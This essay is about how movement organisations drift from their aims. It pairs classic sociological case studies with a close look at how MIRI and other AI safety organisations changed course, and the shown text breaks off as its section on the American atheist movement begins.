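# How idea-driven movements drift from their aims, and what that predicts for AI safety

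## What drift is, and how it differs from learning

Social movements and the organisations that serve them often end up pursuing different aims from the ones they started with. Some water down their aims, some become more extreme, and some split because their members no longer agree on what the aim was. Sociologists have written about this since at least 1911, when Robert Michels published a study of how party leaders come to rule their own parties. The subject now bears on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. A handful of people with a mailing list did much to start that effort around 2000, and it now includes companies that build some of the most capable AI systems.

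An organisation that has changed its aims may have drifted, or it may have learnt something. The two look much alike from outside, because in both cases old members complain and leaders give reasons for the change.

### The terms

A movement is many people acting towards a shared aim, with nobody in charge of them all. For example, parents across a city may want slower traffic outside schools. Some write to councillors, some stand at crossings, and most only sign petitions. A movement organisation is a formal body that pursues the movement's aims. The parents create one when a few of them register a charity and hire a coordinator.

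An organisation drifts when what it pursues in practice changes in a way that its stated purpose does not justify and that it has not openly argued for. The charity has drifted if, five years on, its coordinator spends most of the week arranging street parties and nobody ever put the case for that to the members. Revision is a change of aim or method that people argue for openly, using new evidence, and could defend to the original supporters. If the charity finds from the collision records that most injuries happen at a bus stop round the corner, publishes the figures and moves its campaign there, it has revised its plan, even though it has changed course just as much as in the first case.

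Goal displacement is drift in which a means, such as survival, funding or growth, replaces the end it should serve. For example, a charity holds a sponsored run to pay for a crossing, the run gets bigger every year, and eventually the proceeds pay for the next run instead of the crossing.

A schism is a split in which a faction leaves or is expelled because the sides disagree about what the group is for. For example, half the committee wants cars off the road, the other half wants a crossing, and the first half leaves to found its own group. Capture is control of an organisation's decisions by an interest that its founders did not set it up to serve. For example, a maker of speed cameras pays the coordinator's salary, and soon the charity recommends cameras for every street. Oligarchy, Michels's subject, is control by a small, entrenched group whose interests differ from the members'.

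The term AI safety organisation covers companies, nonprofits, funders, public institutes and campaign groups whose stated purpose includes preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Among the companies, OpenAI says it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic says it wants the world to make the transition to transformative AI safely. Both build advanced AI, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists them with Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to build AI better than people at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that says it tries to raise the odds that humanity gets through the same transition safely, and that wants governments to be able to halt the development of such AI.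 Funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pay for efforts to make a catastrophe less likely. Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute test models so that governments understand the dangers, and campaign groups such as PauseAI ask for an international pause. Anthropic and MIRI state nearly the same aim, even though Anthropic builds frontier AI and MIRI wants that work stopped. Because these purposes are so broad, comparing an organisation's conduct with its mission statement will rarely settle whether it has drifted.

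### Four questions

Four more specific questions help to tell drift from revision.

1. Did the end change, or only the means? Changing the means is ordinary good sense. The trap is that anyone can make a change of end look like a change of means by describing the end vaguely enough, so it is best to take the end from what the founders wrote, and especially from what they said would count as failure.
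2. Did the reasons come before the change or after it? Members can still contest reasons that leaders publish beforehand. Reasons that turn up later may be perfectly good, but they may also be excuses.
3. Who gained from it? Gain proves little by itself, since good decisions also pay. But a change that brings its proposers money or power needs a stronger argument than one that costs them something.
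4. Would the original supporters accept the argument? They need not like the conclusion. What matters is whether people who gave time or money for the first aim could see, from their own starting point, why the new course follows. Often nobody has asked them, which makes this the hardest of the four to answer.

### The Singularity Institute changes its mind

MIRI is a good test case because it reversed itself so completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, using "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to create such intelligence as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption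 was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI want what its makers intend.

Preventing extinction was already an aim in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which proposed the institute and explained its purpose. Yudkowsky counted as failure any event that sterilises Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. Yudkowsky thought the most likely cause was nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, and wanted to build a superhuman AI first to prevent the catastrophe. The method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to do so again. The target date was 2010, and preferably 2005. Yudkowsky also wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations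 that passed.

Read this way, the institute's end stayed the same, but its belief about AI changed from seeing it as a remedy to seeing it as a danger. The institute did not always describe its end that way. When it gained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". By that statement the end did change, or was at least set aside for later. MIRI has not entirely dropped it. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) still lists among the charity's purposes, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "with humane, stable goals", and Bourgon writes that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Bourgon also says that MIRI's goal throughout has been for the long-term future to go well, but that is too loose to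 be a useful test, since almost any change of course would fit it. The definition of failure in the 1999 plan is a much better test, and by that definition mostly the means changed.

The record on timing is mixed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued at near-book length that an AI's builders must design benevolence into it, and warned that the harm from failing could be arbitrarily large. The institute still went on planning to build one. Writing six years after the event, Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the real break from that plan to late 2002, when he saw that his earlier proposals would have been fatal and concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code.

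The institute's public wording was also slow to change. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), copied a passage from the institute's website that still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A donor who relied on the website in 2004 could easily have funded the old aim. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax returns gave the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. By June 2010 outsiders had the new version. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI. The institute's written case was still incomplete in 2012. After Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that some of the complaints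 were correct and that the institute had not answered others "in clear argumentative writing".

MIRI handled its next major change better. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon explained the following January that MIRI had less hope of a technical solution in time and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. The post includes a dissent from a colleague who thought research was still MIRI's real strength. More than two years before the change, MIRI had told its readers that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI therefore gave its reasons partly before the change and partly within months of it. But Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had already told the institute twenty years earlier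 that it was wrong to ignore the political process, at a time when Yudkowsky expected any AI regulation from Congress to be unworkable.

Yudkowsky's account is that he lost by the change of plan. He writes that people trying to build general AI lose nearly all their standing with one another if they admit they are not ready to write code. That is plausible, but he is the founder describing his own case. A less friendly reader could point out that the institute outlived the collapse of its first plan, kept the same leading thinker and acquired a new reason to exist, which is roughly what goal displacement looks like. The *Timeline* records a fundraising drive in 2005–06 in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020, but both came too late to explain a decision made in 2002. The 2023 turn has brought no apparent financial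 gain either. MIRI spent about $5 million more than it took in in each of 2023 and 2024, and its net assets fell during 2024 from $19.7 million to $15.2 million. These deficits don't prove sincerity, since they may only mean that fundraising went badly, but they make it hard to argue that MIRI changed course for the money.

The original supporters seem to have divided. *Creating Friendly AI* carried warm endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Goertzel later broke with the institute's view in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" is, roughly, that anyone who builds advanced AI without first establishing that it is safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that there were risks, but after at least skimming everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, he could find no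 "clear logical argument" for the stronger claim. He was only one endorser, and was trying to build general AI himself, so his case is weak evidence about supporters at large. His complaint is still relevant because he objected to a missing argument and not just to an unwelcome conclusion. Someone who backed the 1999 plan out of fear of extinction could follow the later reasoning step by step, but someone who wanted the Singularity for its own sake, or who had signed up to fight regulators, would have had much less reason to accept it.

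On balance this was revision, done honestly as far as anyone can tell, but written up late. Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument rather than something he observed, so a reader who thinks revision requires new data will be less willing to call this revision.

### The selection problem

A commenter on Bourgon's post warned that movements usually drift far from their original mission when they grow by seeking converts, and that religious and political history supplies "dozens of examples". There probably are dozens, but they don't show that such movements usually drift, because nobody has counted the ones that grew and kept their original mission.

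Historians are drawn to failure and scandal, and they rarely write books about groups that spend forty years quietly doing what they said they would do. This can make drift look much more common than it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 movement organisations drift, and that scholars write up 30% of those but only 3% of the rest. There would then be 60 histories of drift and 24 of constancy. A reader who generalised from all 84 would conclude that about 71% of organisations drift, when the true figure is 20%.

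In general, if *p* is the true share that drifts and a drifting organisation is *r* times as likely as a steady one to attract a study, then the share of drift in the literature is

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

Nobody knows *r*, how many times more likely a drifting organisation is to be written up than one that doesn't drift. If 71% of the organisations in the literature drifted, the rate among all organisations is 71% when *r* is 1, but about 11% when *r* is 20. Reading more case histories does not help, because they are all selected in the same way.

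The filter distorts our view of what causes drift as well as how common it is. If every drifting group in the library had a forceful founder and one rich donor, those traits will look like causes, even if the steady groups had them too. Groups that collapse within a year or two are also underrepresented, because they often leave no papers. The filter applies to MIRI too, since people discuss its reversal because it was dramatic and its founder wrote about it at length.

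The kinds of evidence about drift therefore have to do different jobs:

- Case histories, such as those of American atheism and environmentalism, can establish the order of events and show how one step led to the next. A single good one can also refute a claim that drift always happens. They cannot give a rate, and the historian, knowing how the story ended, tends to find the signs of it early on.
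- Statistical and paired comparisons include organisations that held steady, which is their great merit. They can suggest which features go with drift. They are weaker on cause, because two unions or two charities that differ in their voting rules usually differ in a dozen other ways.
- Surveys can tell us what members think and why they say they left, though a survey of current members misses everyone who has already gone. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually by asking people to react to a described or invented group, which is a long way from ten years on a committee.
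- The records of AI safety organisations fix dates and exact wording, as the tax returns do for MIRI. They are poor evidence of motive, interested parties wrote most of them, and they cover few organisations over few years.
- Charters, trust deeds and contracts set out who may overrule whom. Whether anyone will actually do it comes out only when the purpose and the money pull in different directions.

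## Theories of drift and the case studies they came from

Most of what sociologists believe about drift comes from studies of single organisations, written between 1911 and the late 1970s. In *Social Movements*, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald (1988) group several of the writers as an "institutional school" and add that hardly anyone else in sociology before 1970 looked at what happens to a movement once it is under way. The theories are therefore detailed but rest on very few cases. In each, an organisation takes a sensible step, such as hiring officials or finding allies, that later distorts its aim.

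### Michels and the German Social Democrats

In 1911 Robert Michels argued that a small group of officials ran the German Social Democratic Party, much as small groups ran the conservative parties it despised. The party promised to make Germany democratic and claimed to run itself democratically already. It was then the largest and richest socialist party in the world, and in 1912 it won a third of the national vote. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, Michels joined the party as a student, held administrative posts for several years and left disenchanted.

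Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, and Tolbert and Hiatt both reconstruct the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The party grows until its members can no longer meet and decide things together. Very large meetings do still happen, but they tend to cheer through resolutions that a small group would have questioned.
2. Members hand decisions to delegates and try to keep them on a short leash. This makes the party too slow to react to events, so the members loosen the leash.
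3. The work divides into specialised offices with their own rules. The people who run them learn things that nobody else knows, and replacing them gets more costly every year. They also control the party newspapers, travel at the party's expense and become practised speakers.
4. The officials come to live differently from the members. A factory worker who becomes a party official now has a desk and a salary, and would face financial disaster without them. Leaders protect one another, and they deal with able rebels by bringing them into the leadership.
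5. The leaders' livelihoods now depend on the party's survival, so they avoid anything that might provoke the state into breaking it up. The party has become an end in itself.

No step requires bad faith, and Michels thought the leaders mostly meant well. In the 1915 English edition, he cited the First World War, which Europe's socialist parties had failed to oppose despite their principles. He thought they had failed because their existence depended on the national state.

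Max Weber, Michels's mentor, read an advance copy and replied in December 1910 with objections that, in Drochon's view, still cover most of what critics say today. Weber argued that power need not make people cautious, since the Jacobins used theirs to revolutionary effect during the French Revolution. He also argued that control is mutual. A shoemaker has power over customers who can't make shoes, but they also have power over the shoemaker because they pay for the shoes. Party members likewise have power over their leaders because they pay dues, vote and turn up to argue.

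The objection to Michels that matters most for drift is that the rank and file seem to have preferred better living conditions to revolution. Michels had taken from Marx the belief that workers are naturally revolutionary, so when he saw a party that talked about revolution and practised reform, he concluded that the leaders had betrayed the workers. But if the members preferred better living conditions, the leaders were doing what their members wanted while departing from the party's programme. An organisation can have either oligarchy or drift without the other.

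The Social Democrats still look like a case of drift, because they changed without admitting it. In the late 1890s Eduard Bernstein, one of the party's theorists, argued that it should drop the revolutionary talk and admit to being a party of reform. The party congress condemned that position in 1903, but the party went on practising reform.

Michels's "iron law" is also less absolute than its reputation suggests. The famous English line is "Who says organisation, says oligarchy", but Drochon notes that in the German original Michels wrote only of a tendency to oligarchy. In the 1915 edition he named two counterweights: education, which makes members better critics of their leaders, and competition between rival oligarchies. The 1925 edition, which appeared when he was sympathetic to Fascism, omits this passage.

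Michels's evidence was narrow. The branch he knew best, in the university town of Marburg, consisted largely of artisans and printers who deferred to educated men like him, whereas Weber thought industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant. Michels also defined democracy as direct rule by the members, so any delegation counts as a loss of democracy. The best-known exception to his theory is an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, which kept two rival parties going inside it and changed its top officers fairly often. Statistical tests across many organisations better show how common such exceptions are.

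Tolbert and Hiatt point out that in 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made nearly the same argument about American companies that Michels had made about political parties. When thousands of people each own a few shares, none of them can control the managers, who are then free to run the firm for their own benefit. Some later tests found that firms with concentrated ownership made higher profits, but others found no such link. A charity whose board picks its own successors has no members or shareholders who could vote the leaders out, so it is mainly the last part of Michels's argument, about salaries and survival, that applies to it.

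### Weber on life after the founder

Weber's own theory starts from the loss of a leader instead of from growth. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he described charismatic authority, in which people obey someone because they believe that person has exceptional gifts. In its pure form it has no salaries, fixed offices or written rules. It is unstable because it depends entirely on one person.

When a charismatic founder dies, the followers have to find a successor. They can look for signs that identify one, accept the founder's nominee, choose among themselves or keep the succession in the family. They can also attach the charisma to an office, so that whoever holds the office is supposed to have it. Meanwhile, the founder's closest helpers have spent years on the mission and want a secure living from it, so they create paid posts and rules about who may hold them. Weber called this the routinisation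 of charisma. Many people in the resulting institution have positions to protect, and the founder is no longer there to correct them if they lose sight of the mission.

The early Franciscans fit Weber's theory well. Francis of Assisi forbade his friars to own property or handle money, and shortly before he died in 1226 he wrote a Testament telling them to keep to that. Four years later the friars asked Pope Gregory IX for guidance, and he ruled that the Testament did not bind them and that outsiders could hold money for their needs. Within decades a faction called the Spirituals was demanding a return to the original poverty, and the papacy eventually suppressed it. It is arguable whether the change was drift, since the friars asked openly and an order with thousands of members could hardly live as a dozen wandering preachers had. Weber's theory is about why the change came and doesn't settle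 whether it was justified.

### Merton on rules that become ends

Robert Merton's mechanism operates through ordinary officials and requires neither an entrenched leadership nor a founder's death. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he observed that a large organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and promotes those who do. After some years, the staff value the rules for their own sake and stop asking what the rules are for. When an unforeseen case arises, an official applies the rule anyway and defeats its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

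His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials turned him down because he had left the country to go to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

Peter Blau came closer to testing the idea in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), a study of two American government agencies. One was an employment office, where supervisors judged interviewers by how many people they placed in jobs. In a section that relied heavily on those figures, interviewers hid vacancies from one another to improve their own scores. In another section, where the staff had more job security and the supervisor cared less about the figures, interviewers shared vacancies and filled a larger proportion of them. Blau also found that officials who felt secure often welcomed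 new duties. So rules and targets are more likely to displace an agency's aims when people's jobs depend on them.

### Selznick on the price of local support

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. The agency had powerful enemies, and it made a principle of working through local institutions. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied how working this way affected the agency.

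The agency handed most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers. Both had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions so that they stop threatening it. Sometimes this is only for show, as when an organisation sets up local committees with no real say, but the colleges in the Tennessee Valley got real power. Their allies inside the agency used it to oppose other federal programmes that helped poor farmers, and to resist public ownership of the land around the new reservoirs. Tenant farmers and black farmers got little out of the arrangement.

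In return, the Farm Bureau defended the agency in Washington, and the electricity programme survived. This makes the case harder to judge than the word "capture" suggests. The leaders gave up part of the agency's purpose to save the rest, and they may have been right that they could not have both. But they presented the arrangement as grass-roots democracy and did not acknowledge the trade-off, which made it very difficult for anyone to ask whether they had given up too much.

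The same pressure acts on much smaller organizations. In *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor Peoples' Cooperative Farm*, Finney and McGranahan (1972) found that the farm's working goals had been partly displaced, which they treat as an adaptation to uncertain surroundings.

### The pension clubs

The theories so far describe organisations with plenty of support. Sheldon Messinger studied what happens when support declines. He opens his 1955 article by observing that a movement's organisations may remain intact long after the movement has lost momentum, and that sociologists had paid little attention to how they adapt.

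His case was the Townsend movement. In September 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, wrote to the local newspaper proposing a pension for everyone over 60. The proposed amount later settled at $200 a month, on condition that the pensioner retired and spent the money within 30 days. A national sales tax would pay for it, and the spending was supposed to end the Depression. Within about a year there were more than a thousand Townsend clubs. The encyclopaedia entry *Townsend Plan* reports that by 1936 the organisation claimed over 3.5 million members and had more than 20 million signatures on its petitions. Another entry, *Townsend Clubs*, puts the claimed peak at five million members, so the membership figures are best treated as exaggerations. Members were enthusiastic, though. The magazine American Heritage describes a convention of 11,000 delegates in Cleveland, with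 banners that ranked Townsend alongside Washington and Lincoln.

Then the government introduced a pension of its own. The Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* says that Roosevelt thought the plan unworkable, and mentions some evidence that he brought forward Social Security partly to counter the plan. The movement may therefore have helped create the program that made it redundant. Quarrels over whom to back in the 1936 presidential election also hurt the movement, and the war later brought jobs.

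Messinger found that the leaders who remained put more and more of their effort into keeping the organisation alive. They raised money by selling members goods such as vitamins, and the clubs became places to play cards and meet friends. The pension plan was still the official purpose, but hardly anyone did much to advance it. He concluded that organisations left behind by a declining movement tend to put their own survival first, even if that means neglecting their mission.

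The selling is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because it began nearly at the start. Townsend's partner was Robert Clements, a real estate broker, and History News Network describes the pair as a doctor who led a social movement and a businessman who earned commissions. In Senate testimony, apparently from 1935 and published by the Social Security Administration, Clements explained that members saved soap labels and bottle caps, and that manufacturers paid the organisation a rebate on the goods. Time's *The Congress Men Money Methods* reported on a later congressional hearing, where investigators produced a letter in which Townsend discussed hiring paid organisers for a membership drive and wrote, "There might be millions in it." The accounts from before July 1935 were so disordered that the accountants wanted about $40,000 to audit them.

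So the organisation was commercial from the start, but its campaigning shrank. In 1936 the soap labels accompanied a huge petition campaign, and by the early 1950s there was very little campaigning left for them to fund. Comparing the effort put into the aim from year to year is a better way to detect this kind of drift than checking whether an organisation raises funds. Weber's account of what follows a founder's departure does not explain the change, because Townsend was still in charge.

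### The polio foundation

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had the opposite problem, because it achieved its aim. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and the comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send their dimes to the White House. The foundation, now called the March of Dimes, says on its website that it spent the next 17 years funding vaccine research while its volunteers helped polio victims. On 12 April 1955 it could announce that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked.

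David Sills was studying the foundation's volunteers at the time and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation had to face the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done. Sills expected the foundation to carry on, since many volunteers valued it for more than its work on polio. By then, Tolbert and Hiatt note, it also had a full-time staff, long-term contracts for facilities and a lot of skill in managing volunteers. In 1958 it announced that it would take on birth defects and arthritis. The Social Welfare History Project reproduces an old fundraising photograph from the transition, with an appeal for "birth defects, arthritis, and polio". Birth defects eventually became the main cause. Tolbert and Hiatt remark that this is a much broader goal, and presumably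 a harder one to reach.

This is the standard example of an organisation looking for a reason to exist, and some evidence supports that reading. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalled in an interview for Columbia University that on the day of the vaccine announcement the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, told the press it was considering moving into mental health, which he called the country's greatest problem. The foundation then chose something else, and Lasker did not know why. Mental health, arthritis and birth defects have little in common except that a large charity could raise money for them.

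But this isn't clearly drift. Sociologists usually call it goal succession, to distinguish it from goal displacement, and that seems right here. The foundation had finished its first job, announced the new one publicly and asked donors to pay for it under the new description. The staff gained by keeping their jobs, but a working network of volunteers and donors is hard to build and easy to lose, and someone who gave dimes to protect children from paralysis could reasonably want to protect them from birth defects too. Lasker complained that O'Connor had picked the wrong disease, but she wanted the foundation to carry on. The weak point in calling this goal succession is that the foundation decided to continue before it looked for a new purpose.

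### The temperance women

Joseph Gusfield's *Social Structure and Moral Reform* (1955) is a study of an organisation that refused to adapt, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. The union began in 1874 and campaigned for total abstinence from alcohol. The United States adopted Prohibition in 1920 and repealed it in 1933. By 1955, moderate drinking was normal in the middle class from which the union had drawn its leaders.

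The Woman's Christian Temperance Union could have kept its standing by endorsing moderate drinking, but it stuck to abstinence and lost standing as a result. Gusfield looked up the occupations of local officers' husbands at several dates between 1885 and 1950, and found that the leadership had moved down the social scale as better-off women left. In the nineteenth century the members had been prosperous women trying to help poor families, and had also worked for labour reform and votes for women. By the 1950s they were mostly indignant at respectable people who drank.

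The union therefore kept its central aim but lost much else, including most of its wider social programme. It stayed faithful if its purpose was abstinence, but if its purpose was to help families ruined by drink, it arguably kept the method and gave up the purpose. In either case, it shows that a movement organisation can lose public favour for decades without moderating its demands.

Verta Taylor interviewed 57 women who had been active in the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s. Her research, as Pamela Oliver summarises it in a reading list for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924*, found that the movement had survived in small, exclusive and centralised groups with strong commitment to the cause. These groups passed ideas and contacts on to the next wave. Closed membership and control by a few people helped them survive, but Michels would have treated both as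 warning signs.

### Zald and Ash on when drift happens

By the early 1960s the standard theory, which combined Weber with Michels, held that a movement organisation that finds a secure place in society will become bureaucratic, make peace with that society and put its own survival first. In 1963 Mayer Zald asked students in a seminar to think about the theory's limits. Garner and Zald (2012), in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, recall that Roberta Ash (later Garner) chose to sit the final exam because she thought of herself as lazy and did not want to write a paper. Zald read her answer and decided at once that they could turn it into a paper.

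In the resulting article, *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), Zald and Ash deny that any iron law makes organisations more conservative or preoccupied with survival. They split the standard story into three changes (more moderate goals, more attention to maintaining the organisation, and control by a few) and argue that any of these can happen without the others. They then list conditions that make these changes more or less likely. Most of the conditions concern supporters, rivals and the public mood, because Zald and Ash build on Selznick's view that an organisation is always responding to its surroundings.

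One distinction does a lot of the work. An inclusive organisation asks little of its members, perhaps a subscription and some sympathy. An exclusive one asks for a great deal, such as years of training, strict obedience or a change in how they live. The main claims are roughly these:

- **Growing conservative.** The standard story fits best when an organisation is becalmed. It has a niche and an income, it has stopped growing, and nobody expects to win soon. Members lose interest, and the leaders control whatever rewards are left.
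- **Growing radical.** If the leaders are more radical than the members, then apathy and oligarchy make the organisation more radical, because nobody holds the leaders back.
- **Splitting.** Exclusive organisations split more often, and so do those whose beliefs encourage members to question authority. When a founder's charisma turns into routine, the core tends to become more cautious while radical groups break away.
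- **Merging or joining a coalition.** This is most likely when victory is close, or when working together brings in more money and members.
- **Vanishing.** An organisation is more likely to disappear after success if its goal was specific, if another organisation created it, or if members came only for the cause and not for the company.

The pension clubs and the temperance union make more sense in these terms. Members of a Townsend club paid small dues and hoped for a cheque, so when Social Security arrived they had little reason to stick to the original plan. Temperance women had pledged to live without alcohol, and Zald and Ash expected demanding commitments like that to protect an organisation from outside pressure. The Franciscans closely fit the claim about charisma, since the Spirituals broke away from a cautious core. The Anti-Corn Law League fits the claim about specific goals.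 It campaigned against British tariffs on imported grain and disbanded in 1846, after Parliament voted to repeal them.

The polio foundation is a harder case because Zald and Ash's propositions lead to conflicting predictions about it. It should have vanished because its goal was so specific, but it should also have survived because it had its own volunteers and donors all over the country. Zald and Ash didn't say how to weigh one proposition against another, and with more than a dozen to choose from, a historian can nearly always find one that fits after the event. Their list is much more useful as a set of things to check than as a way to predict what a particular organisation will do.

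The claim about splits also has clear exceptions. The National Organization for Women, which most members could join by paying a subscription, split twice. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) describes how conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference when the organisation backed abortion rights at the urging of radical East Coast chapters, and then formed the Women's Equity Action League. The second split was over support for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to write women's equality into the Constitution. Both splits came within a few years of the founding, when members were still finding out what they had joined. Zald and Ash's distinction doesn't account for this, and research on the psychology of splits covers it more fully.

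Similar groups can also come into conflict over money even when they share an aim. A later paper, *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979), proposed that such conflict grows as funds get scarcer. Its example was the NAACP, the oldest of the large American civil rights organisations, and its Legal Defense Fund. The two had separated in 1957, under pressure from the tax authorities, so that gifts to the Fund would stay tax-deductible. For 22 years donors confused the two, and gifts meant for one often went to the other. There was some tension throughout, but the NAACP did not move to stop the Fund from using its initials until civil rights money was drying up.

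Donors can also decide which groups in a movement grow. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that wealthy patrons gave mostly to the moderate organisations in the black movement. A movement can therefore become more cautious on average without any organisation changing its aims.

### Jenkins and the radical church staff

Zald and Ash had said that oligarchy could make an organisation more radical. Jenkins described such a case in *Radical Transformation of Organizational Goals* (1977), a study of the National Council of Churches, the main cooperative body of the mainline American Protestant denominations. The Council was a fairly conventional church agency in the 1950s, but during the 1960s it took up civil rights and supported striking farm workers in California.

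Ordinary churchgoers had not asked for this. Jenkins traced it to the council's professional staff, many of them clergy with more radical politics than the average member. The churches were prosperous, the staff had gained control over programmes and budgets, and ordinary members paid little attention. Michels described nearly the same conditions, in which officials have the knowledge and the money, and the members are passive. But he had assumed that salaried officials would want a quiet life. The council drifted in a different direction because its staff had chosen church work to change society and had enough independence to try.

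Later events suggest a limit. *Christianity Today*, an evangelical magazine that disliked the council's politics, reported in *NCC Board Passes Sweeping Political Policies* that conservative voices were almost absent from one board meeting during the Vietnam War, and predicted that many churchmen would reconsider their support. *Pluralism and Consensus* (1977), published in the friendlier *Christian Century*, argued that national church bureaucracies had not fully taken into account that churches are voluntary organisations. By 1989, according to *Christianity Today*'s *Ecumenism*, the member churches' contributions had fallen by more than half since 1975 after inflation, and the professional staff had shrunk from 187 to 61 over two decades.

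Mainline denominations were losing members anyway, and the council's general secretary blamed their changed place in American culture. Some of the money would probably have been lost whatever the staff did, so the evidence doesn't quite show that the members were retaliating. Still, the case suggests that Weber was right about the shoemaker. Leaders can ignore the people who pay them for quite a long time, but they need reserves or other donors to do so indefinitely.

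Whether this was drift depends on whose view counts, the board's or the original supporters'. A staff can change its aim sincerely and openly and still fail to persuade its members. Here the board debated its positions and published them, but the debate took place among people who mostly agreed already, and many of the original supporters never accepted the argument.

Jenkins's study also contributed to a debate about whether professional staff make movements more moderate. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, some researchers found that they do, while others found that even where this happened, it kept the movements from collapsing. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) agreed with critics of formal organisation that disruption works and can happen without it, but rejected their claim that formal organisation necessarily stops people from mobilising.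 It is probably more useful to ask what the professionals believe and who can cut off their funding.

### The mechanisms compared

The table lists each mechanism with a case that fits it and one that does not.

| Mechanism | Condition that triggers it | Observable sign | Case that fits | Case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials become indispensable and protect their positions | The organisation outgrows direct decision-making, and officials live on its salaries | The same few people hold office for years, control information and absorb their challengers | German Social Democrats | International Typographical Union, which kept two competing parties |
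| Charisma turns into routine | The founder dies or leaves, and the staff want secure livings | New offices and incomes, and official reinterpretation of the founder's words | Franciscans after 1226 | Townsend movement, which drifted with its founder still in charge |
| Rules or targets become ends | Staff keep their jobs or win promotion by meeting them | Officials apply a rule where it defeats its purpose, or work to improve the figures | Balchen's citizenship application; the competitive section of Blau's employment office | The more secure section of the same office |
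| Outsiders gain a share in decisions | The organisation needs the support of a group that could block it | The programme shifts towards that group's interests, under a more flattering description | Tennessee Valley Authority's farm programme | The same agency's electricity programme, which the bargain protected |
| Upkeep replaces the aim | Public support drains away, but the staff and branches remain | Less effort each year goes into the stated aim, and more into sales and social events | Townsend clubs by the early 1950s | Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which kept demanding abstinence |
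| A new aim follows success | The organisation wins while it still has staff, donors and volunteers | Leaders decide to continue before they have chosen what to do | Polio foundation after 1955 | Anti-Corn Law League, which wound itself up |
| A faction breaks away | Membership is demanding, or beliefs invite members to judge their leaders | Factions accuse each other of betraying the purpose, and one walks out | The Franciscan Spirituals | National Organization for Women, which asked little of most members and split twice |
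| Leaders pull the organisation towards more radical aims | Leaders are more radical than the members and control the money | Official positions move away from members' opinions, and contributions may later fall | National Council of Churches in the 1960s | German Social Democrats, whose entrenched leaders practised reform |

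## The rise and break-up of the American atheist movement

The American atheist movement of the 2000s had very few of the offices, salaried officials and dues-paying members found in the organisations that Michels and his successors studied. It grew out of a few bestselling books and many blogs, and about ten years later it had split into two camps that disagreed about what atheists should campaign for.

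The main academic study of the break-up is *Whatever happened to new atheism?* (2025) by Steve Kettell, a political scientist at the University of Warwick. It follows the movement from start to finish, mostly through participants' blogs, talks, interviews, podcasts and videos, with opinion polls and Google search figures as background.

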